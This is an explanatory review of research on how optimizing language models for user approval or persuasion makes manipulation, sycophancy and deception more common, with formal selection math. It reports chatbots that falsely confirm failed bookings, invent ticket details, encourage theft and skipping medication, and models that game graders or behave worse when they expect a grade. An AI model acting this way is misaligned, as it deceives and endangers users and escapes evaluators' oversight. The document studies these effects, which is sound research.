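# How optimizing language models for persuasion or user approval shifts them toward manipulative tactics

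## What is being optimized, and what counts as manipulation

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by imitating large amounts of text. Developers then have people or other programs rate the models' replies, and further training makes the better-rated kinds of reply more common. Many of these ratings depend on how a person reacts, such as whether users like an answer or whether it changes a listener's mind. A reward of this kind depends only on the reaction, and people sometimes react well to flattery, invented facts or pressure. Researchers have therefore asked whether training for approval or persuasion makes models manipulative, and under what conditions.

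In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that books flights through a software tool, and arranged for the tool to return an error. The user sees the conversation but not the tool. If the chatbot reports the error, the user tends to give it a thumbs-down. If it says the booking went through, the user gives it a thumbs-up and learns the truth only afterward. The chatbot can also talk the user out of booking, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. Training on these ratings did teach the chatbot to lie, but the incentive to lie existed before any training and is separate from what the model learned.

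### From ratings to behavior

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. Suppose a booking chatbot answers a failed request a hundred times and falsely claims success in four of the answers. If users rate those four highest, the update makes such claims a little more common. The next hundred answers might contain ten of them, and the process repeats without anyone having to ask the model to lie.

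People cannot rate every reply that training produces, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Its output for a conversation is a number that serves as the score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model at Meta that estimates the probability that a user will put a heart on a reply, trained on a million examples from the company's chatbot. A reward model can also learn patterns its developers don't want. Meta's gave some justified refusals low scores, because users tend not to react warmly to being refused.

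One simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which reply the user sees but not the model itself, though developers can also train the model on the selected replies, as Han and colleagues did with N = 4. A larger N means more optimization pressure, which is how strongly the process favors high scores over the model's original behavior. During training, developers typically control this pressure by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point, and a weaker penalty lets the model move further from that point to raise its score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes both settings as versions of one mechanism, in which pressure amplifies any bias already in the score.

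Experiments on manipulation often replace the human too. In the booking case, a language model wrote the travelers' messages and gave the feedback. Williams and colleagues judged that repeatedly deploying such chatbots on real people would be very costly and might be unethical. They concede that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for at least a minority of users. Training runs also produce more text than people can read, so researchers use LLM judges to label replies as harmful, manipulative or fabricated. These labels need checking against human ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against 5,401 crowd-worker annotations of 499 chatbot messages.

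### Two targets: approval and persuasion

User approval means any sign that a user liked a reply or a conversation. Han and colleagues list several: a thumbs-up, whether the user keeps talking, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Williams and colleagues give three reasons for chatbot companies to train on such signals: users provide them for free, while annotators are expensive; satisfied users use the product more; and the signals let a model adapt to individual tastes.

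Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation does not show that pleasing people more would keep them longer. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often when ending a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for predicted hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The sign-off probably did users little harm, but it did not serve them any better either. Researchers call it feedback gaming when a model earns good ratings by influencing the people who give them without serving them better. They call users gameable if they give good ratings to replies that harm or mislead them.

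Persuasion success is a measured change in what a listener believes, chooses or does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measures it as a belief shift. The listener rates their confidence in a claim from 0 to 1 before and after the conversation, and the shift is the final rating minus the initial one. If a juror's confidence in convicting rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the prosecutor scores 0.7.

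The parties with a reason to optimize for persuasion are more varied. Wei and colleagues mention models that negotiate prices, run businesses, raise money for charity or encourage people to look after their health. Advertisers already do something close to it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Meta model that learned to write ads from data on past ads' performance and raised click-through rates in a large test. Jones and Bergen's review of research on persuasive models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), adds political campaigns and fraud. Some people also want to be persuaded, and pay coaches and weight-loss programs for it.

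Training for approval and training for persuasion reward different behavior when a user is wrong. Agreeing with the user may earn a thumbs-up, but a model trained to persuade gets no reward unless the user's belief changes. One would therefore expect approval training to favor flattering the user's existing opinions, and persuasion training to favor whatever changes a reluctant user's mind, such as invented evidence. These tactics can overlap, since flattery may also make a user easier to persuade.

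All the targets base the score on the result. Wei and colleagues call this kind of reward outcome-only. Under it, a sound argument and a made-up fact get the same score if they move the juror equally far. Their formal account of good persuasion therefore adds an alignment score for the means used, and the goal becomes the largest belief shift that keeps this score above a chosen minimum.

### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

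El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They define an output as manipulative if it (1) is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences, (2) does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to degrade the quality or independence of the person's decision-making. Because this definition is based on the output and its likely effects, it can be applied without establishing what the speaker intended.

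The DeepMind evaluation builds on this account. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They count this as a harm in itself, which they call process harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. A chatbot that frightens someone into buying a useful supplement has caused process harm but perhaps not outcome harm.

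Deception is the form of manipulation in which a speaker causes or maintains a false belief because doing so serves the speaker's goal or, for a model in training, raises its score. A speaker can deceive with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and talks about real, recent crashes. Manipulation can also work without false beliefs, as when a speaker plays on guilt.

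The boundary is hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites well-established health benefits but also shames the client's body. The booking chatbot raises the same difficulty. Its claim that the flight is booked is plainly deceptive, but its question about the weather in New York would be good advice if a storm were coming, and a judge who reads only that message cannot easily tell whether one is.

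Carroll and colleagues do not propose a single definition. They describe four dimensions along which definitions differ:

- incentives, meaning whether influencing people raises the system's reward during training;
- intent, meaning whether the system can be understood as planning for the influence;
- covertness, meaning how far people are unaware of the attempt;
- harm to the person.

Because researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert, an experiment that finds a rise in "misaligned strategies" and one that finds a rise in "manipulation" can be measuring different things. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. By that definition, a prosecutor who invents evidence would not be manipulating the jury, since every juror knows that prosecutors want convictions. Wei and colleagues class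 invented evidence as misaligned, along with some entirely open pressure. Of the 42 persuasion strategies in their catalogue, 11 are misaligned, including "belief coercion", with "I urge you to update your belief" as an example. Carroll and colleagues would probably not call that sentence manipulation, because the listener can see exactly what the speaker is after.

For training on people's reactions, it is most useful to define manipulation fairly broadly, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, for example through deception, pressure or a known weakness, instead of giving good reasons. This definition covers the invented evidence whether or not the prosecutor's aim is secret. Emphatic but honest language remains a borderline case, which matters when interpreting experiments that label such language as misaligned.

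Sycophancy is a narrower category, which Shapira and colleagues define as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. They measure how strongly a model's answers endorse false beliefs conveyed in prompts. A model that gets a calculation wrong with no hint from the user is mistaken but not sycophantic. Other researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy and flattery among the features that build trust, which makes people more open to both good and bad arguments. Sycophancy is also deception when a model confirms a false belief because doing so gets better ratings. Overpraising a poem is milder, but it can also get the reply a higher rating than it deserves.

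### Manipulation without an intention

Many accounts of human manipulation require intent, and most accounts of lying require the speaker to disbelieve what they say. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this dispute. Some researchers call any output deceptive if it leads to false beliefs, without referring to mental states. Others define intention through behavior. Jones and Bergen take the second approach when they call deception strategic if a system can give the truth, and does so when rewards or instructions favor it, but misleads when they favor misleading.

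Training can produce manipulation that neither the model nor the developer intends. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If confident claims of success please travelers, the model will make more of them, whether or not it internally represents the traveler as a person to fool. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that designers did not intend. The sources they list include training on approval, clicks or viewing time, and imitation of manipulative passages in ordinary text. They still hold designers responsible for the result.

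A false statement by a model is weak evidence of strategy, because the model may not know the statement is false. Wei and colleagues call a claim a fabrication if the evidence given to the model does not support it. To test whether the model could recognize its fabrications, they later showed it each claim with the evidence and asked whether the claim was true. It recognized some fabrications and accepted others as fact. Both kinds mislead a listener, but teaching a model to spot unsupported claims could help only with the fabrications it had accepted as fact.

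The European Union's ban on manipulative AI techniques can also apply when a system distorts behavior without anyone intending it to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the distortion must be substantial, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Much of what researchers label as manipulation would fall well short of that standard.

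### How often a tactic appears and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its responses that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or actions after talking with the model, compared with people who only read information cards. They call this persuasive efficacy because honest arguments may have produced some or all of the change.

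In the experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) did not reliably predict how well it influenced people (its efficacy). This matters for training because a reward for successful persuasion reinforces whatever works. It makes manipulative tactics more common only where they move listeners further than the honest arguments the model could have used instead. The same applies to rewards for user approval. Training reinforces a lie about a booking if the lie pleases users more than the truth does. If users in the experiment could see the tool's error message, the lie might well please them less.

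### Three claims to test

"Optimizing for influence produces manipulation" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

The most basic claim is that manipulative replies score higher than the honest replies available to the model. In the booking case, the setup almost guarantees this, since the simulated travelers dislike errors and cannot see the tool. The claim may fail with other listeners and other tactics. For example, a threat might make a juror more resistant, and an exaggeration might make listeners trust the speaker less.

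Training may not find manipulative replies even when they would earn more reward. Williams and colleagues stress that their model was not certain to learn manipulation, even when every user gave exploitable feedback. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly every test, and their method could discover better-scoring replies only by random sampling. If a model never falsely claims success in its sampled replies, users have no such claim to reward. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data, training or capacity. Other reward signals, such as one for accuracy, may also outweigh the gain from manipulation.

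The word "reliably" adds the claim that this happens across most settings, including different models and tasks, real as well as simulated people, and the mixed rewards that companies use. An experiment designed to reward lying can show that models learn to lie through training. How often lying is rewarded in a deployed chatbot depends on its users, what they can check, and whether they rate it before or after they discover the lie.

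## Theory: when optimization makes a manipulative tactic more common

How much more common a manipulative tactic becomes during training depends on how often the model already uses it, how well it scores against the alternatives, and how much optimization pressure developers apply. To explain sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that connects these quantities. The formula also applies to any other measurable trait of a reply, such as whether the reply contains a threat or an invented fact.

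### How a reward reweights replies

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the reply y before this training. A reward model gives each reply a score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities q(y) that raise the average score without moving too far from the old ones. The usual way to express this trade-off is to maximize

average score under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

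where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and equals zero only when they are the same. The number β expresses the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty for moving away from p.

The best possible q has a simple form:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here exp(βr) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power βr. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the model's original replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. To check that this solution is optimal, call it Q. For any q, the objective equals (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(q, Q). The first term does not depend on q, and KL(q, Q) is zero when q equals Q and positive otherwise, so Q maximizes the objective. In this ideal case, training creates no new replies and only changes how often the model gives each existing one, by a factor that grows exponentially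 with the reply's score.

Now let g(y) measure the trait, for example 1 if the reply is manipulative and 0 if it isn't, and write w(y) for the weight exp(βr(y)). After training, the average of g is the old average of g × w divided by Z, and Z is just the average of w. Subtracting the average of g before training gives

change in average g = [avg(g × w) − avg(g) × avg(w)] / avg(w)

with all averages taken over the original replies. The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and w. It is positive when replies with the trait tend to carry larger weights than replies without it. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries with exp(βr) among the replies the model gave before training.

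### A worked example

When each reply is classed as either manipulative or not, the formula means that training multiplies the odds of a manipulative reply by the average weight of manipulative replies divided by the average weight of the others.

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies to failed bookings falsely claim success, and that these replies all score one point higher than the honest ones. The odds of a false claim start at 1 to 9. Optimization with β = 1 multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.7, which raises the share of false claims to 23%. With β = 3, the odds are multiplied by about 20 and the share reaches 69%. If the false claims scored one point lower than the honest replies, their share would fall to 4% at β = 1. Stronger optimization is therefore not harmful in itself, because it also makes lies that users dislike less common.

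| Share before training | Scores 1 higher, β = 1 | Scores 1 higher, β = 3 | Scores 1 lower, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 4% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When optimization pressure is weak (small β), exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the share of manipulative replies changes by roughly β × s × (1 − s) × the difference in mean reward between manipulative replies and the rest, where s is the starting share. Whether the share rises or falls then depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. In the booking example at β = 0.1, this approximation and the exact formula both give 10.9%. At β = 1 the approximation gives 19%, which is too low.

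The factor s × (1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5, when the model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that answers confidently regardless of what the user believes.

When optimization is strong, comparing average scores can give the wrong answer, because exp(βr) puts so much weight on the highest scores. Suppose every honest reply scores 1, while manipulative replies usually score 0 but one in a hundred scores 10. Manipulative replies then average only 0.1. If they start as 10% of all replies, their share falls to 9% at β = 0.3 but rises to 90% at β = 1, almost entirely because of the replies that score 10. A developer who tested this reward under light training would see manipulation decline and could wrongly conclude that more training would reduce it further.

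### Rare tactics, absent tactics and repeated rounds

The bottom row of the table follows from the multiplication, since a probability of zero stays zero whatever the weight. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows the same result with a small simulated learner. Even a trait strongly associated with reward becomes neither more nor less common if none of the available actions display it.

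Repeated rounds of training can make even a very rare tactic common. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is manipulative and has the same one-point advantage. A single round at β = 1 raises the share to just under three in 10,000. But if each round starts from the model the last one produced, and penalizes distance from that model, the odds of a manipulative reply grow by a factor of e every round. The share is about 1.5% after five rounds and 69% after ten. If developers instead keep penalizing distance from the original model, the β they chose limits the total shift, however long they train.

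A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it could produce almost any tactic. In practice, it matters more whether a tactic appears in the scored replies. A tactic that occurs once in 10,000 replies has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. For this reason, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration, meaning which behaviors a model tries during training, deserves as much attention as the reward.

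### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar law. For any reply y, let U(y) be the probability that another reply drawn from the same model scores no higher. If y is one of N candidates, it beats the other N − 1 with probability U(y) raised to the power N − 1. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N × U(y)^(N−1). The same subtraction as before then gives

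change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This result describes the sampling exactly (ignoring ties), whereas the formula for training describes an ideal end point that real algorithms only approach.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not the distances between them. If the 10% of replies with false claims all outscore the honest ones, even slightly, it selects one of them unless all N candidates are honest. With N = 4, the number Han and colleagues used at Meta, 34% of the selected replies contain false claims, and with N = 16, 81% do. If the replies with false claims always score lowest, one is selected only when all N candidates contain them, which for N = 4 happens once in 10,000 prompts.

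### How raters' bias enters the reward

In training from human feedback, the scores come from people, who typically see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The most common statistical model for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If raters choose reply A over reply B 73% of the time, the log-odds are ln(73/27), or about 1, so the reward model should learn to score A one point higher than B. The false claims in the worked example had this same one-point advantage. Even a 55% preference for the false claims, which gives a gap of 0.2, would raise their share from 10% to 12% at β = 1 and to 17% at β = 3.

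To analyze sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues compare replies that agree with a user's false belief with replies that correct it. They define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices perfectly, this bias equals the mean reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies, so under weak optimization pressure, sycophancy grows on that prompt exactly when the bias is positive. The bias favors whatever the user believes rather than one side of an issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still produce a reward model that favors agreement.

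Sycophancy does not necessarily spread when most raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer 90% of agreeing replies to a typical correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible however large the majority for agreement. Conversely, a tactic that most raters mildly dislike can become more common if raters overwhelmingly prefer it in a few comparisons.

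Real preferences may not fit the statistical model. For instance, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When preferences don't fit, the sign of the bias predicts the sign of the reward gap only if the bias is large relative to the model's error. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with a bias of 0.32 toward agreement in which the best-fitting reward model still scores agreement slightly lower.

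Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. First, a rater may like the reply that seems kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. They cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred even after controlling for truthfulness. Second, the rater may hold the same misconception as the user and take the agreeing reply for the correct one. From this second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as with thumbs-ups and hearts in consumer chatbots. Users who rate their own conversations always share the user's mistake, whereas an independent rater shares it only some of the time.

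### Raters who cannot see everything

Bias is not the only way a manipulative reply can gain an advantage. Fair and sensible raters can also reward deception if they see only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater observes some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the outcome they believe occurred. Training then maximizes how good the model's behavior looks, which they split up as

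apparent quality = true quality + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose an honest report of a failed booking is worth 2 to a traveler, and a false confirmation is worth −3 because of the trouble it causes later. If the traveler believes the false confirmation, they value it at 5. They overestimate it by 8 points, so it appears better than the honest report.

Under partial observation, training that fully optimizes appearances can produce behavior that is worse than the best available. The equation implies that evaluators must then overestimate this behavior more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation, as when an agent that installs software hides error messages from the log its user reads. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices some real quality to make its good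 work visible. Overjustification may be wasteful, but it doesn't have to mislead anyone, so the result doesn't guarantee deception.

Better raters would therefore not solve the booking chatbot's problem unless they could also see the tool's output. But training raters to resist flattery might well reduce the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, because raters in that setting can read the entire reply.

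### How often the reward favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They built prompts from factual questions. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate, then scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

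The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the majority. The share favoring agreement was slightly higher when users challenged an answer, and it was similar across reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Optimizing a system for these rewards would therefore make it more sycophantic on a large minority of questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

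They then split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose where the reward favored agreement and fell elsewhere, as the theory predicts. A version of that model given full training on human preferences was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

These measurements are weaker evidence about human approval than they may seem. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies, so the best-of-N test mainly shows that the tilt carries over from one set of replies to another. The two groups of replies also differ in style. Telling a model to support the user may make its replies warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length, so some of the tilt could be a preference for encouragement. At least one prompt, in which the user asks for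 the model's favorite color and suggests blue, has no factual answer. The reward models are also small compared with those companies can build. Still, the tilt would matter in a product with millions of users even if it affected a much smaller share of prompts.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A tactic can spread even if no rater favors it, as long as it tends to occur in replies that score well for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a training step, let ω be the probability of a reply after the step divided by its probability before, and let s be the reply's score on some trait. Then

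change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + avg(ω × change in s)

Whether a text contains flattery does not depend on which version of the model wrote it. For traits like this, s stays constant, so the last term is zero and only the covariance remains. Replacing ω with exp(βr)/Z gives the formula of Shapira and colleagues. The Price equation is more general because it holds for any update, whatever the algorithm and however far the model is from the optimum.

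Soubki and colleagues tested it on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which option was right, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were correct across runs, from 10% to 90%. They then gave the trained models wrong hints and measured how far the answers followed them. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Adding up the covariances over the run reproduced the measured changes to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

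The training produced a model that relied on whatever it was told, even though the reward contained no mistake and no rater preferred agreement. Sycophancy is a somewhat loose label for this, because relying on a hint that is right 75% of the time is a sensible strategy for a weak model. The experiment shows a shortcut carried over to a setting where it fails. The same mechanism could still favor manipulation. If users prefer detailed answers, and a model's detailed answers contain more invented facts than its short ones, then training for detail will make fabrication more common, even if nobody would choose a fabrication over a truth.

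The Price equation describes a change but cannot forecast it, because ω can be computed only after the update. Forecasts need further assumptions, but they have had some success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that combining a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions of how behaviors changed than starting frequency alone. In a related test, an equation fitted to a single run predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

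### Where real training departs from the ideal case

Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and an optimizer that reaches the exact solution. Real reward models make mistakes, and strong optimization tends to find replies that they score too high. Some of those replies might be manipulative and others merely strange, like Meta's affectionate sign-offs. The theory describes what happens to a given tilt, but it can't be used to predict which errors a particular reward model contains.

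It also holds the scores fixed, whereas in a real product they can change as people learn. Travelers who arrive at the airport without a ticket will probably stop giving a thumbs-up to confirmations, and training a reward model on later ratings would then reverse the advantage. Conversely, users who come to rely on a chatbot may reward flattery more over time. When companies combine several rewards, the formula applies to the total. If false claims gain one point in approval but an accuracy check subtracts one and a half, their share falls from 10% to 6% at β = 1. The theorem also gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the rise in sycophancy, provided developers can detect agreement reliably.

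Perhaps the formula's most important omission is generalization. It treats every reply to every prompt as a separate quantity, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding a false claim about a flight therefore changes how the model answers questions about hotels, and possibly medical questions. It can also raise the probability of replies that the model never produced during training. So whether a tactic that was absent during training appears later depends partly on what the model learns from the tactics that were rewarded.

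### Local tactics or a general aim to please the grader

A chatbot could learn to claim success whenever a booking tool fails, or it could learn a broader habit, for example working out what its grader wants and delivering that. Both habits earn the same thumbs-up in training. In new situations, however, a model with the broader habit could use any tactic it expects to please, including ones it never tried in training. Researchers call a model that acts on its beliefs about what gets rewarded a reward-seeker.

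Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to detect such models. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership or users want the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If both copies do what their documents say the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. The documents must put the two parties in conflict, because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might follow it on the assumption that users wanted the same thing.

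They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run that trained capabilities without safety training. In one coding task, the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference arose because it became more honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. Harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, showed a similar trend. As the run progressed, the model sided more with the grader, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

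Rewarding an open OpenAI model for exploiting flawed tests strengthened the effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The difference could be due to how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which a learner can handle each task either through a local skill or by reasoning about the reward. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Even if reasoning about the reward starts out rare, adding enough different tasks makes it dominate, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The toy model assumes that getting better at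 a task in one way does not help with the other, which its author considers unrealistic. A commenter objected that it also ignores the overhead of reasoning about the grader, because if such reasoning works only on top of local skill, a model might do better to improve the skill directly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers verified it across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, given the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings across thousands of subjects is varied in this sense,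 and pleasing the user is useful in nearly all of them.

High scores alone don't determine which motivation a model acquires. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They add that in ordinary chat a model might rely on simple habits for satisfying users, and that it might reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

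An Anthropic experiment suggests that a model can learn to misbehave mainly when it expects to be graded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. Its refusals broke down when the prompt mentioned a grade and made the grader clearly visible. If training for approval works the same way, a chatbot might mislead people mainly when it expects a rating, and a safety test that gives no sign of a rating could miss the problem.

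## Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a chatbot with ordinary safety training would learn to manipulate people if developers kept training it on users' ratings. The booking chatbot that hides failed reservations comes from this study. They also trained chatbots to provide therapy, advise on risky choices and discuss politics. Language models played all the users. Researchers have since extended the work to users whose wishes the chatbot cannot see and to models that reason before they answer.

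### How the training worked

Most methods for training on human preferences compare two replies to the same prompt, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has normally seen only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. It makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They applied it in rounds:

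1. The current chatbot holds conversations with simulated users.
2. Another model rates each reply from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. KTO updates the chatbot, and the next round starts from the updated version.

Out of 160 conversations, this gives ten good examples and ten bad ones. Even if all 160 replies were responsible, training would still favor the ten that users liked best. If those ten were slightly more indulgent than the others, the next round would start from a slightly more indulgent chatbot. Williams and colleagues continued training until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a company would probably choose that one. The results don't seem to depend on KTO. In early trials, simply training on the best conversations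 gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The same model wrote the users' follow-up messages and produced their ratings, except in the advice setting, where Williams and colleagues found Llama's ratings too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that no run had to reuse one. Conversations had one chatbot reply in the therapy and politics settings and two in the others.

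GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, scoring conversations from 1 to 10 on traits such as harm and deception. A conversation counted as problematic if its score passed the midpoint. For risky advice, Williams and colleagues instead measured the share of simulated users who took the risky action.

### What the chatbots learned

In the therapy setting, users describe one of twelve problems, including gambling, smoking, theft and violence. At first, Williams and colleagues made every user gameable, so that all of them rated the chatbot highly for endorsing the behavior. Before training, the model almost never endorsed it. After a few rounds, it began to encourage users and stopped mentioning the consequences, and the share of harmful replies on the most dangerous topics approached 100%. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets is considering taking medication from work to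 sell. The trained chatbot describes this as borrowing against future winnings and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

When a search failed, the original booking chatbot usually told users that something had gone wrong. After training, it invented results or carried on as if nothing had failed, for example by asking for more details. When a user asked about a film festival and the database returned an error, the trained chatbot offered a $50 weekend pass with made-up dates. The developer's instructions prohibited giving ticket information that had not come from a successful search, but they made the deception easier to learn by pointing out that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

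In the advice setting, users are undecided about taking a risk. In one case, an organ-transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication, and the trained chatbot answers that missing one dose probably won't make a huge difference. GPT-4o-mini then estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the program uses that probability to choose the outcome at random. Users who take the risk come back pleased and tend to rate the next reply more highly. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the risk, partly because the chatbot stopped mentioning the downsides. This was the only setting in which the model gave some problematic replies before training.

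Simulated liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users asked political questions in wording that hinted at their views. The original model already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree more strongly and less critically. When a user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary for change, the trained chatbot praised Stalin. But Williams and colleagues considered the chatbot's replies particularly problematic for only one of the four groups. With the other three, it mostly learned ordinary sycophancy.

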